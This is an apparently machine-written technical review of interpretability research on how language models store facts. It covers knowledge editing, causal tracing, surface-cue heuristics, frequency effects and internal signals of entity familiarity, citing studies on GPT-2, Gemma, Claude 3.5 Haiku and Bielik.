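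The plural neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Switching it off also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together. Switching off the number neurons changed probabilities a great deal but overturned at most 5.2% of the model's predictions. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

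Causal tracing separated facts from grammar somewhat better. On factual prompts, MLP layers still had an early effect and attention a late one, on average, though the MLP layers also had a weaker late effect. This pattern largely disappeared for grammatical agreement.

The researchers then tested whether ROME edits behave like facts. If a model has learned that the capital of Canada is Rome, it should also prefer "Canada" to "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". They tested this symmetry with 703 edits to a country's capital and 234 edits in the opposite direction, such as "Ottawa is the capital of Italy". To test synonymy, they changed a person's field of work in 568 cases. If an edit moves the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should then rank "linguist" above "philosopher".

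| Edit | Follow-up test | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeded | GPT-2 XL: passed follow-up | LLaMA-2 7B: edit succeeded | LLaMA-2 7B: passed follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | Reverse statement | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |
| City as a capital | Reverse statement | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Field of work | Matching occupation | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |

Before an edit, the model presumably favored the old occupation in most cases, so a result near 50% probably means that the edit carried over to the new one quite often, rather than that the model was choosing at random. Still, a person who had learned the new fact would pass nearly all of these tests. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words likely after others. They do not consider these patterns knowledge, because what the model expresses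 depends on the wording.

Edits also tend to fail when a question requires a further inference. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which one edit changed Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then have placed his university in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed about 50% of such tests, compared with about 90% of tests that only rephrased the question.

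### What a failed edit can show

One reply is that these failures show that the editing method is poor, not that the model lacks knowledge. This reply is convincing for symmetry. ROME changes what a layer produces when it receives the key for "Canada", but the prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain that name, so nothing in the method would make the edit apply there. Meng and colleagues had already noted that changing both directions takes two edits.

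Models can do much better on reverse questions about facts they learned in ordinary training. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer such questions about most of the facts it had encoded. GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-2 XL, so the results are not directly comparable, but they make it risky to draw conclusions about learned facts from edited ones. However, a model may answer in both directions because it has stored two separate associations, each of which Niu and colleagues could describe as a pattern of token expression.

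The synonymy failures need a different explanation, because the name "Anaxagoras" appears in both prompts and should produce a similar key. ROME chooses the new value to fit a particular sentence about the person's field of work, so the value may not work for sentences about occupation. The edit also changes only one MLP layer. If some attention heads store associations, as Geva and colleagues found, they could still link Anaxagoras to "philosopher". Training a model on documents that state the new fact changes many more weights and might affect more of the related prompts.

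A model's failure to draw an inference also doesn't show that it lacks the facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B on 46 questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. The model could handle both steps separately but answered only 19.6% of the combined questions correctly. When the researchers moved the hidden state for the first step's result to where the second step needed it, accuracy rose to 50%. That figure is generous because they knew in advance where to move the state and counted a question as correct if any combination of layers worked. Still, in the cases that this corrected, the model had the information but had failed to bring it to the right place.

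Hase and colleagues question whether editing can tell us where facts are stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer had almost no relation to how well edits at that layer worked, although edits should work best where a fact is stored if tracing finds that place. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

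Edits worked well even in layers where tracing found little information about the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because each layer adds to the hidden state, an edit in one layer may be able to override what others contribute. They also tried other versions of the editing task, such as erasing or strengthening facts, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. In their view, causal tracing shows where the hidden states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

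This weakens editing as evidence for either side. ROME's success does not confirm that the edited layer stored the original fact, and its failures on symmetry and synonymy do not show that the model lacked factual knowledge. Niu and colleagues do establish that the methods are not specific to facts, because they also locate and change grammatical number. Showing that a neuron or layer affects an answer is therefore not enough to show that it stores a fact.

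A single MLP layer may also not have factual knowledge on its own. In the standard account, recalling even one fact takes several components, and whether the model still answers correctly when a question is reworded or reversed depends on how they work together. Niu and colleagues themselves call for research on the whole circuit, the set of connected components that produces an answer. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* studies these circuits for factual, linguistic and commonsense knowledge in GPT-2 and TinyLlama.

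Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, also reject the idea that each fact is stored in a small, fixed set of neurons. They argue that the neurons researchers locate are tied to a particular query rather than to the fact itself, and that attention helps select which of these neurons the model uses. If so, two wordings of the same question can depend on different neurons, and editing the neurons used for one wording may not change the answer to the other.

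## Correct answers that come from cues instead of the fact

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have learned only that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. In a test that counts correct answers, the model counts as knowing the fact in both cases. Meng et al. and Geva et al. used such a test to choose their prompts.

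*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares the problem to a quiz in which a contestant correctly names French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but then says "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The contestant scores 50%, but the second answer suggests that the first was only a guess from the name "Jean". BERT gave the same two answers. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors.

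### Three kinds of surface cue

The simplest cue is an overlap between the name and the answer. To complete "Fiat Multipla is produced by", a model only has to repeat "Fiat" from the prompt.

A name's apparent origin can also suggest an answer. "Tommy Nilsson" sounds Swedish and "Harumi Inoue" Japanese, and in both cases the guess is right. A model that guesses this way must have learned which names are common where, but it would give the same answer for anyone with that name.

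A prompt may favor the same answer for any subject. If a model tends to put "London" after "was born in", it will often be right about people born there. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this tendency in models that, like BERT, fill in missing words. They blanked out the person's name as well as the place, so the models had to predict a birthplace without knowing whose it was. They then compared these predictions with those for named people. In more than half of the relations they tested, the correlation between the two sets of predictions was above 0.6. The prompt therefore had a strong influence, though the correlation doesn't show how many individual answers came from it.

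### Removing the helpful names

LAMA is a benchmark that turns facts into sentences with a missing word. Poerner and colleagues made a harder version, LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names"), by using two filters to remove questions. One filter removed every question whose answer was part of the subject's name, which was 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

The other filter dealt with people's names. For Jean Marais, the researchers asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, and separately asked the same about "Marais". If French was among its top three answers for either name, they deleted the question about his native language. This filter removed 58% of the questions about native language.

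For comparison, they tested a version of BERT in which a single vector, derived from Wikipedia's text and links, replaced the tokens of the entity's name. This version had information about the entity but not the spelling of its name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations.

| Questions | BERT base | BERT large | BERT base with entity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
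| Original LAMA | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| LAMA-UHN (both filters) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT base lost nine points, while the version with entity vectors lost only one, so the remaining questions were not much harder in general. BERT base did worse because it could no longer use the names.

LAMA-UHN is still an imperfect test of knowledge. The filter deletes the question about Marais even though BERT may have stored the fact that he spoke French as well as an association between "Jean" and French. The filter also relies on BERT's associations, so names that help another model may remain. Neither filter checks whether the prompt favors an answer by itself.

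### Sorting predictions with PRISM

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used a method called PRISM to collect separate sets of examples for different ways a model can arrive at a prediction. Each model needs its own sets because models differ in the facts they have stored and the cues they have picked up.

PRISM checks whether a prediction completes a fact, is confident, and does not depend on a surface cue. A prediction completes a fact if the prompt names a subject and a relation and the predicted word has the right type, such as a place after "was born in". PRISM sorts predictions into four scenarios according to which of these criteria they meet, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL.

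| Scenario | Criteria | Source of the examples | Prompt and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Does not complete a fact | Wikipedia sentences | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Completes a fact without confidence | Obscure real subjects | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (correct: Philadelphia) |
| Heuristics | Completes a fact with confidence, using a cue | Invented subjects | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
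| Exact recall | Completes a fact with confidence, without a cue | Well-known real subjects | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The researchers measured confidence by how consistently the model made a prediction when they reworded the prompt. For each of seven relations, they used at least five wordings, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it appeared for only one. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples.

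The heuristics scenario uses names from an online generator, none of which matched an entity in Wikidata, a public database. A model cannot have learned facts about people who don't exist, so any confident answer must come from something other than a stored fact. GPT-2 XL answered that Serok Nuvrome was Ukrainian for six different wordings of the prompt. It also completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

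These controls reveal a weakness of paraphrase tests. A factual association has to work across wordings, but an answer based on a cue in the name can also stay the same, because rewording the question doesn't change the name. Agreement between wordings therefore rules out a lucky guess, but the model may still be guessing from the name each time.

Saynova and colleagues tried to identify the cue by looking for overlapping words and asking the model in which city or country the name is common. They also replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" to see whether the same answer remained likely. In 1,771 cases, GPT-2 XL gave a confident answer about an invented name and they found no cue. More than half of these cases concerned invented capital cities, for which the researchers had no name filter. Some of the answers seem to come from a famous person with the same surname. The model placed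 "Nina Schopenhauer" in philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" in anthropology, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon.

Because the filters miss cues like these, PRISM also requires exact recall examples to have a correct answer and a subject with a popularity score of at least 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019. The researchers found exact recall for 191 facts in GPT-2 XL and 601 in Llama 2 13B. These counts don't estimate how much the models know, because the method is meant to produce clean examples and leaves out any fact that a model has stored but could also guess.

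PRISM varies the wording but always asks the model to finish a sentence. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) compares different kinds of tasks. When a model learned to complete a sentence with the right fact, it also succeeded on that fact in other formats in 62–94% of cases. When it learned to choose the right answer from a list, it succeeded in other formats, excluding true/false judgments, in only 3–42% of cases. A correct choice from a list is therefore weaker evidence than a correct completion that the model can use the fact.

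### The facts behind the earlier recall studies

Saynova and colleagues applied their filters to 1,209 facts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, which the earlier work on recall also used. They found a possible cue for 510 of them. In 335 cases the prompt favored the answer, in 155 the person's name did, and in 20 both did. For 365 facts, the popularity score was so low that the model had probably not memorized them, and 172 of these were also among the 510. Only 478 facts, about 40%, had a well-known subject and no detected cue.

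A model may not use a cue that appears in its prompt. One way to test this is to add noise to the subject's name, which should make little difference if the prompt alone produces the answer. Noise raised the probability of the answer for 22 facts, and the researchers had detected a prompt cue in 18 of these. Across all the facts, noise tended to matter less where the prompt favored the answer (a rank correlation of −0.41).

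Some prompts contain most of a collocation. After "professionally plays the sport of ice", the next word is "hockey" whoever the athlete is, and "expertise is in the field of quantum" leads to "physics". The model may just be completing a familiar word pair, but the test counts the answer as a recalled fact.

### Causal tracing by scenario

The researchers then repeated causal tracing, which adds noise to a name and restores one hidden state at a time, on 1,000 examples of each scenario. In a plain average, predictions with a high probability count for more because they have more probability to lose. They therefore divided each effect by the probability that the noise had removed:

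normalized effect = [P(noise, one state restored) − P(noise)] / |P(clean) − P(noise)|

For example, if noise lowers an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.10 and restoring a state raises it to 0.35, that state has a normalized effect of 0.5.

For exact recall, the effect peaked in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name, which matches the standard account. For generic text, the middle layers had no special role, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, as they did for guesswork. For answers based on cues, no position stood out, although the end of the name mattered more than it did for generic text. The two Llama 2 models showed essentially the same differences.

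When the researchers mixed examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average again showed the peak in the middle MLP layers. Nothing in the average revealed that about two thirds of the examples were not recall. The researchers say this could have happened in the earlier studies, but they don't claim that it did.

They also blocked the last position from attending to the name, as Geva and colleagues had done. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for exact recall, compared with 60% in the earlier study. The drop was 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text. When the answer came from a prompt cue, blocking attention to an invented name raised the answer's probability, as expected if the name only interfered.

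These results support the standard account for facts that the model recalls, but they also show that this account does not cover every correct answer. However, the scenarios differ both in how the model presumably arrives at an answer and in how familiar the names are, since exact recall uses well-known names and heuristics uses invented ones. Name familiarity could therefore explain part of the difference in results. A small classifier identified the scenario from the tracing results with 72–78% accuracy, where chance would be 25%, but it may have learned to tell real names from invented ones. The tracing results also changed when the researchers used low-probability predictions, with the last token playing a larger role.

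### Toronto, Ottawa and other frequent companions

A cue in a name or prompt can lead a model to the correct answer about a subject that never appeared in training. Co-occurrence can do this only if the subject appeared in the training text, though the text need not have stated the fact. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) uses Canada as an example. If "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times, a model that relies on these counts will name Toronto as the capital. Zhang and colleagues mention this as an error that models have made, but Kang and Choi explicitly present it as hypothetical.

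Kang and Choi also found real errors of this kind in GPT-J. They counted the documents in its training data, the Pile, that mentioned both the subject and a given answer. GPT-J gave Google (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744) as the owner of Bell Labs. It gave Tokyo (43) instead of Kyoto (14) as the place where the film director Yutaka Abe died. In 38% of its errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did.

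For the rarest pairs of subject and answer, this share rose to 95%. Part of that rise is automatic, because almost any wrong answer has a higher count than a right answer whose count is near zero. The clearer evidence is that even for these pairs, the wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject.

Kang and Choi tested a method that picks, from all the possible answers for a relation, the one that appears in the most documents with the subject. It got about 60% of the facts right, roughly as many as GPT-J did when choosing from the same answers. So a good score on this benchmark doesn't distinguish a model that has stored facts from a table of counts. GPT-J may still not work like the table, since the two could reach the same score in different ways.

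### More documents, better recall

Many studies have found that models recall a fact better if the training data mentions it more often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, rose from 25% to above 55%.

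People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not harder in themselves. To test for a causal effect, the researchers took samples of questions, removed all the documents relevant to them from the training data, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all the data, so the documents themselves seem to affect accuracy.

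Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often people write about an entity. Across about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, accuracy generally rose with popularity, and the trend was stronger in larger models. The exception was questions about an entity's country, where accuracy was high even for obscure subjects and did not rise with popularity, which suggests that the models guessed from the names.

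Frequency still matters in recent models. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of the field, report persistent failures on rarely mentioned knowledge despite larger models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them against databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted the formula

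quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters and S the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality. Near the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in the number of works raised quality by about 0.08. At either end the curve is flat, so frequency should have little effect on models that recall almost nothing or almost everything.

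### Why frequency does not reveal what a model stores

Documents that mention two entities often also state how they are related, so these correlations don't show that a model stores only how often words appear together. Kandpal and colleagues inspected 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information. With more such documents, a model would improve whether it learned the fact or only the co-occurrence. Removing the documents takes away both the statements of the fact and the co-occurrences. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to remove only the sentences that state the fact and keep the others that mention both names.

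Frequent co-occurrence may even help a model develop something more general than a list of word pairs. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for relations that a model represents in a particularly simple form:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the hidden state for a subject such as Miles Davis, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The researchers estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of a relation and tested whether they also worked for other pairs. In one test, they used W and b to change the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would predict another musician's instrument for him.

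The success rate correlated strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (r = 0.82). It was close to 100% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. For the OLMo models, it did not matter whether pairs reached this count early or late in training.

A table of co-occurrence counts has no such structure. If the possible answers are Toronto and Ottawa, it must give the same city for Canada's capital and its largest city, because the counts don't include the relation. A model with a separate W and b for each relation could get both right. Merullo and colleagues' results are also correlational and come from only three models, and a simple mapping does not guarantee correct answers. But the results show that a model can have a strong frequency effect and still have representations that work across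 many pairs.

A model might also have stored a rare fact but have trouble retrieving it, as GPT-5 did with the encoded facts it could not recall directly. Frequency would then affect how easily the model retrieves a fact rather than whether it has stored it.

### When the frequency effect disappears

Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment on national capitals shows how much such findings depend on the test. It repeats a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues, who put statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" before the question and found that models still give the memorized answer more often for frequently mentioned countries. The pattern appeared in 17 of the 31 models in the new study. In Pythia 12B, the share of answers from memory rose from 10.9% for the least frequently mentioned tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most frequently mentioned tenth.

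The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned even rarely mentioned countries well because they saw so much text, about 36 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Alternatively, the study's frequency estimates, which come from general word counts, may not match Qwen's training data.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital too rarely for frequency to make much difference, in at most 2.4% of cases in any group of countries. This can't be the whole explanation, because before post-training (the stage that turns it into an assistant) the model answered from memory in 21–32% of cases and still showed no upward trend.

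Qwen3-14B had stored nearly all the capitals despite its low rate. With the standard question, it favored the memorized capital over the false one in 0% of cases. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, it did so in 95%. This 95-point difference is the largest effect of wording among the 31 models compared, and it exceeds the 80 points given in the paper's abstract. An evaluator using only the standard question would have found no frequency effect and almost no sign that the model had memorized the capitals.

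## The internal signal that an entity is familiar

A person can recognize a name without remembering anything about who it belongs to. Language models have a similar internal signal, which differs between names that appeared often in their training data and names that did not. Here, familiarity means only this signal, whether or not the model can recall any facts about the entity. Familiarity and recall usually occur together, because a model tends to recall more about an entity when its training data contained more about it. A measurement that separates famous names from obscure ones could therefore reflect either familiarity or recall.

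### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a hidden state x as a sum of many fixed directions:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Researchers call each direction d a latent, and b is a constant. A latent's activation a is zero for most inputs, so only a few latents are active at once. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers look at the text that activates it.

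Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata. They asked the models for attributes of each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded entities with exactly one right answer. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess an attribute or know only facts they did not ask about.

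They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent that fires on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For latents that detect unknown entities, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. To find latents that work for names in general, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four entity types and left out any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

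The best latent for known entities in that model fires on LeBron James, San Francisco, the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The best latent for unknown entities fires on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These activated the unknown-entity latents more often and the known-entity latents less often, which suggests that the latents do not just detect made-up names.

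The researchers tested whether the latents affect behavior by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

x_new = x + αd

They did this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about entities it does not know. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of 100 such questions, whatever the type of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer to a question it had previously declined, about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

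The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. Part of the effect occurs through the attention heads that extract attributes from a name during recall. These heads attend more to known names, and adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names.

The vector added in these interventions was about twice as long as the hidden state, and the result depended on its exact size. When Ferrando and colleagues asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered "Berlin, Germany", although he counted as unknown. With moderate steering, it replied that it had no access to such information. At the highest strength, the reply began with the fragment "criminator".

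### When "known answer" features misfire

Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in March 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability research site. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder but also estimates how its latents, which they call features, influence each other.

In a chat, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. A name increases their activation through "unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses these features, and the model apologizes that it has no record of him. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress these default features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer"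 features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, who is less well known, none of the "known answer" features were active, and the model declined without any suppression.

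So the "known answer" features can be active when the model has no answer. The model had evidently learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, since it guessed a famous paper from that field, but it could not recall the requested fact. The features responded to the person, but whether the model can answer also depends on the question.

The Anthropic researchers are unsure whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or a plausible guess based on the entity. Some of their results also do not fit their account well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

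### Frequent strings and recallable facts

The words "Yellow Submarine" appear together in a great many texts, while "Turquoise Submarine" hardly ever occurs. "Yellow Submarine" is also the only one of the two that names a famous song, and the only one the model could have learned facts about. A latent that fires on one title and not the other could depend on any of these differences.

Separating them takes a design with four cells, in which the frequency of the string and the ability to recall facts vary independently.

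| | Model can recall the facts | Model cannot recall the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent string | "Yellow Submarine" | "Andrej Karpathy", when the question asks for a paper |
| Rare string | "Michael Joordan", if the model still answers "basketball" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

A latent that responds to frequent strings should fire on both examples in the top row, whether or not the model can answer. A latent that responds to recallable facts should fire on both examples in the left column.

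The separation score cannot distinguish these possibilities if it only compares the top left cell with the bottom right one. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of names in the top left cell, 80% in the top right, 20% in the bottom left and 10% in the bottom right. The effect of each factor is its average difference with the other held constant:

effect of frequency = ½ [(0.90 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.10)] = 0.70

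effect of recall = ½ [(0.90 − 0.80) + (0.20 − 0.10)] = 0.10

The separation score is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, which is the sum of the two effects. If the 80% and the 20% changed places, recall would have an effect of 0.70 and frequency 0.10, but the score would still be 0.80.

Ferrando and colleagues sorted their entities by what the model could recall, so their groups probably include some names from the other two cells, but they did not report results by how often each name occurs. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the same kind of contrast, finding its latents by comparing known entities such as "Harry Potter" with computer-generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez".

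Cases in the other two cells do occur in practice. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, compares models at points 20,000 training steps apart. Between those points, models learned about 8% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together in only one to ten passages, and forgot about 5% of facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages. These figures concern individual facts, so a model may have forgotten one fact about an entity and kept many others.

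One of Ferrando and colleagues' examples falls in the bottom row. Their unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling most readers would understand. If the model can still name his sport, the latent tracks the string more closely than the model's ability to recall facts about him. If the extra letter prevents recall, the example belongs in the bottom right cell and can't show which of the two the latent tracks. They did not report whether the model could name his sport.

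### Other names for the same thing

Aliases and misspellings offer a more systematic way to change the string while keeping the entity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, used them to study neurons that respond to one particular entity. They gave seven models short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" for 200 popular entities, and scored every MLP neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded:

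stability = (mean activation)² / standard deviation of activation

Activations are measured relative to the neuron's normal activity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 would score 50. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

For Barack Obama, the best neuron was in layer 2. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Most variants and misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron. Results were similar for versions of "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages.

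They also activated such neurons in questions where "X" replaced the name, such as "Who is the spouse of X?" Activating the right entity's neuron at "X" put a correct answer among the top five tokens in 63.3% of 109 cases, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may inflate the first figure. The results were weaker in the other models.

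This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B can recognize an entity from different strings. But a neuron for Obama identifies him in particular and is not a general signal that a name is familiar. A model could compute familiarity from neurons like this one, in which case the signal would persist when a name is misspelled, or directly from the string, in which case it might not. Testing Ferrando and colleagues' latents on Yona and colleagues' variants would help to decide between the two.

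A description without the name would be a stricter test. "The striker who scored five goals in nine minutes against Wolfsburg" identifies Robert Lewandowski to anyone who knows about that match. If a known-entity latent fired at the end of this description, it could not be because the model had often seen his name there. Both groups worked with names and their variants, so their results leave open whether the latent fires because the model has often seen the name.

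Translating a name also changes the string, but a model may know less in one language than in another. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small experiment published on a forum, compares English and Arabic prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower. In English, the model gave Paris a probability of 47.1%. In Arabic, its top answer was Dubai, at 31.9%. The Arabic word for "tower", *burj*, may have suggested Dubai because the Burj Khalifa is there. Something about the name "Eiffel" must have contributed, since a prompt about an invented tower also contained *burj* but gave Dubai only 2.8%. A single prompt is not enough to tell whether the name's effect came from familiarity or from an association with tall buildings.

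In the same experiment, 106 features were active for Jordan, Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of three invented people. Switching them all off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.8 points, compared with 7.0 points for random sets of 535 features. The author concludes that the shared features are not the mechanism for recognizing entities. However, they had at least as much effect per feature as the random ones.

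If the signal is specific to entities, common phrases that name no particular thing should not trigger it. *Enumerating objects a model "knows" using entity-detection features*, another forum post, examines a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that activates on two-word names such as "Hong Kong". One attention head contributes by attending strongly to the previous word when the pair is familiar and spreading its attention over about five tokens when it is not. The post uses the model's weights to calculate which word pairs should activate the neuron. The list includes "Harry Potter" and "Tiger Woods" but also "ice cream", "real estate" and "fossil fuels".

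This neuron therefore seems to detect familiar word pairs rather than entities. It also makes mistakes, such as "Marshall Kong" and "Serge Johnson" in the list, perhaps because first names that occur in many known names raise the neuron's activation. Gemma's latents may be more selective, since they are in the middle layers, where the model has processed more of the context. "Ice cream" is also an imperfect control, because a model can know a lot about ice cream. Phrases such as "on the other hand" would be better, because they are frequent but there is nothing to recall about them.

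### Familiar athletes, wrong answers

The most extensive test of the top right cell, where the string is frequent but the facts are missing, was in Polish. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), Brzezinka examined four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The study used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented names of each type. Each prompt asked who or what the name referred to and requested a one-sentence answer. Brzezinka measured the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

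One measure was how strongly the activity in an MLP layer was concentrated in a few neurons:

p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j², concentration = Σ p_i²

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i. The concentration is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons contribute equally. Brzezinka also used the entropy of the same values p_i, which measures how spread out they are, and trained probes on the hidden states.

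The study reports how well these measures separate two groups as an AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better of the two concentration measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 for every model size and type of entity. The probes reached 0.99 to 1.00. Because Brzezinka picked the best layer each time, chance alone could produce values above 0.5, but with shuffled labels, the AUROC rarely exceeded about 0.74.

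Brzezinka also checked whether the models knew who the athletes were. Each model answered every question five times, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the answers by a strict and a lenient standard. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed. The strict standard allowed no factual errors, while the lenient one allowed omissions and cut-off answers but not invented achievements.

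| Bielik model | Famous vs invented athletes (AUROC) | Fully correct, strict judge | Fully correct, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones about as well as the largest, but it gave no fully correct answers about the athletes. It typically identified a person correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship title that Lewandowski never won. These athletes don't fit the top right cell perfectly, because the model could recall something about many of them. Under Ferrando and colleagues' rule, two correct attributes would have been enough to count an athlete as known. The strict judge also failed some answers only because they reached the length limit.

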